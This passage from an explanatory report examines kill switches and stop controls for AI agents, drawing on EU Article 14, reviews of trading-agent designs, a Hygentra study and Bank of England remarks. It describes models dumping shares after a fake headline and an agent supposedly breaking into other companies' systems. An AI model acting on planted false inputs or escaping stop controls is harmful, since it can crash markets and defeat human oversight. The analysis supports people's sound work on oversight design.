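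Article 14's term "safe state" is useful because a sudden halt can leave a task half finished. In Ana's case, Company B's agent would halt safely if it made no new payments but still checked whether the first had gone through, then either issued the ticket or refunded her. But Article 14 doesn't define the term, and a company could argue that its system was safe once its own program stopped, even if another company's agent was still spending.

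Article 14 is less specific than RTS 6. It sets no deadline for alerts, requires no yearly shutdown test and does not mention delegated work or credentials. Like the logging rules, it applies no earlier than December 2027 and only to high-risk systems, so it may never apply to Ana's assistant.

Company A could test a stop button cheaply by running 1,000 trial bookings, pressing stop at a random moment in each, and counting the payments and messages that went out afterwards. It should also count the bookings left half finished, since an agent that stopped instantly but often took money without issuing a ticket would not have stopped safely.

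### Do trading agents have these controls?

Trading agents are the AI agents one would most expect to have copied the controls in trading rules. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a September 2026 review, looked for such controls in 15 academic designs. Two experts rated how well each design would cope with a market shock and resist attack, and the review also audited the seven designs whose code was public.

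*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the 15 papers it examined describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None of the seven code releases enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) outside the model. If TradingAgents, one of the systems studied, lost money as fast as Knight Capital's program did, it would lose more than $40 million before its next decision.

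These are research designs, and none of the released code can send an order to a market. Anyone who wanted to trade with it would have to write the code for placing orders, and could add limits at the same time. The ratings are partly a matter of judgment. Ratings based on code matched those based on papers in only 39 of 63 cases, and a language model's separate ratings differed from the experts' 53 per cent of the time. These disagreements don't cast much doubt on the main finding, because the absence of a position limit is easier to verify than a score.

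There is less evidence about systems in use. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. That figure combines two controls, so it doesn't show how many banks lacked a kill switch.

The review also tested what could happen without these controls. Three language models each sold an entire shareholding after reading a fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The rule that pauses trading in a US share after a sharp price move never took effect in 300 runs. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Automatic freezes and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

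That last result is partly built into the simulation, because agents that can't sell can't push the price down. Real agents would also hold different shares and read different news. Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, but nobody has shown that 400 of them would sell the same share at once. The stronger lesson is that if a false headline can fool a model, a limit that the model applies to itself may fail at the same moment.

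*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines trading agents whose limits sit outside the model. It analyses 2,627 positions that four agents opened and closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. All four authors work at Hygentra AI, which built the agents and sells agentic trading services. About 18 per cent of the positions involved real orders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the rest were simulated trades at live prices.

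Naja and colleagues studied four trading agents that declared in advance the price at which they would cut their losses on each position. They found that 97.5 per cent of the agents' gross losses fell within those limits. Each agent could hold at most five positions at once, and 23 of 24 runs kept to that. The agents also didn't take bigger risks after losing money. One of the four lost money overall even though it followed its rules as well as the others did, so obeying limits didn't make an agent a good trader.

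The high figure is weaker evidence of the models' compliance than it seems, because the models chose what to trade and where to set the stop, but ordinary software placed the orders and closed the positions. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting disabled that software's automatic stops. Citigroup had a similar problem with disabled checks in 2021. A company that relies on an outside limit therefore also needs an alarm that goes off when somebody disables the limit. Hygentra published the trade data, so others can repeat most of the calculations, but simulated orders can't show whether a stop would get the expected price in a falling market.

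### What the Bank of England has said

Officials at the Bank of England have talked about kill switches for AI in finance since at least May 2024, when Jonathan Hall gave a speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, on how AI models could endanger financial stability. Hall sits on the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. According to Global Trading's article, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he said trading algorithms must have "internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch", and that the trading manager would be responsible for any harm. He was giving his personal view. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

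By April 2026 the Bank was using simulations to study whether AI agents would move in herds, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden said in June that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She called it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person review everything an agent does. Ana's booking supports Breeden's point. If the assistant took 50 steps and Ana spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would need 25 minutes, so the assistant would probably save her little time.

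Breeden also raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch. She said research with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank could explore whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown", but she didn't propose a rule. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that finance needs AI rules of its own. Breeden said, more cautiously, that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

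To switch off only the programs that run on a faulty AI model, regulators would need to know which firms use that model. Neither the CAT nor European algorithm tags would show this. For now, regulators would have to stop everyone from trading, as existing market-wide halts do, or ask each firm which model it uses.

In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote about the most advanced models and called for "rigorous model testing", before and after deployment, so that intervention is "both possible and effective" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He thought formal regulation might come later but was the wrong place to start. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is stronger than his wording in those passages. Two weeks earlier the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch,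 according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

Bailey's order has a weakness. A test can show that a stop works, but somebody also needs the authority and the duty to use it.

In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In its assessment that month, the Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The tone has clearly changed since October 2025, but these warnings are still some way from a rule about who must be able to stop an agent.

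### Could a central kill switch make things worse?

A fault in a switch that controls many agents can affect all of them. Breeden mentions CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty routine update disrupted its customers' systems in 2024. If a model provider wrongly halted a model that 10,000 companies used, thousands of people could end up in Ana's position, having paid but received no ticket. A hacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same harm deliberately.

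In markets, the effect of a halt also depends on whether the agents were buying or selling. The freezes in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* helped because the agents were selling. In the flash crash, pauses by firms that would normally have bought had the opposite effect. A regulator that halted every AI agent in a falling market might remove more buyers than sellers, and would have no quick way to check beforehand.

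It also matters who controls the switch. A government could use it against a company it disliked, and a model provider could use it against a competitor that depended on its model. The dispute over the US government's restrictions in June shows that this worry is reasonable.

These are good reasons to keep most stops narrow, but much weaker reasons to have no stop at all, because halting one booking can't crash a market or silence a critic. Wider halts need more protection against mistakes and abuse.

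| What stops | Who could order it | Protection against mistakes and abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The user or the deployer | A log entry and a safe way to finish or cancel |
| One agent, for all its users | The deployer | A risk team that doesn't report to the product's managers |
| One model, for all its customers | The model provider | Approval by two people, and an older version to fall back on |
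| Many companies' agents | A regulator, under a law passed in advance | Published reasons, automatic expiry and fast review by a court |

If halts expired automatically, a mistaken one would do less harm. The E-Mini halt of May 2010 ended after five seconds without anybody deciding that it was safe to resume. Five seconds would be far too short for an agent that was breaking into other companies' systems, so a regulator would need the power to renew a halt, giving its reasons each time.

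Requiring two people's approval takes time. A provider could limit the harm from this delay by letting one person immediately suspend the most dangerous tools, such as payments, while a second person decides whether to halt the model. In the meantime, customers could still use the model to read and write, but agents couldn't spend any more money.
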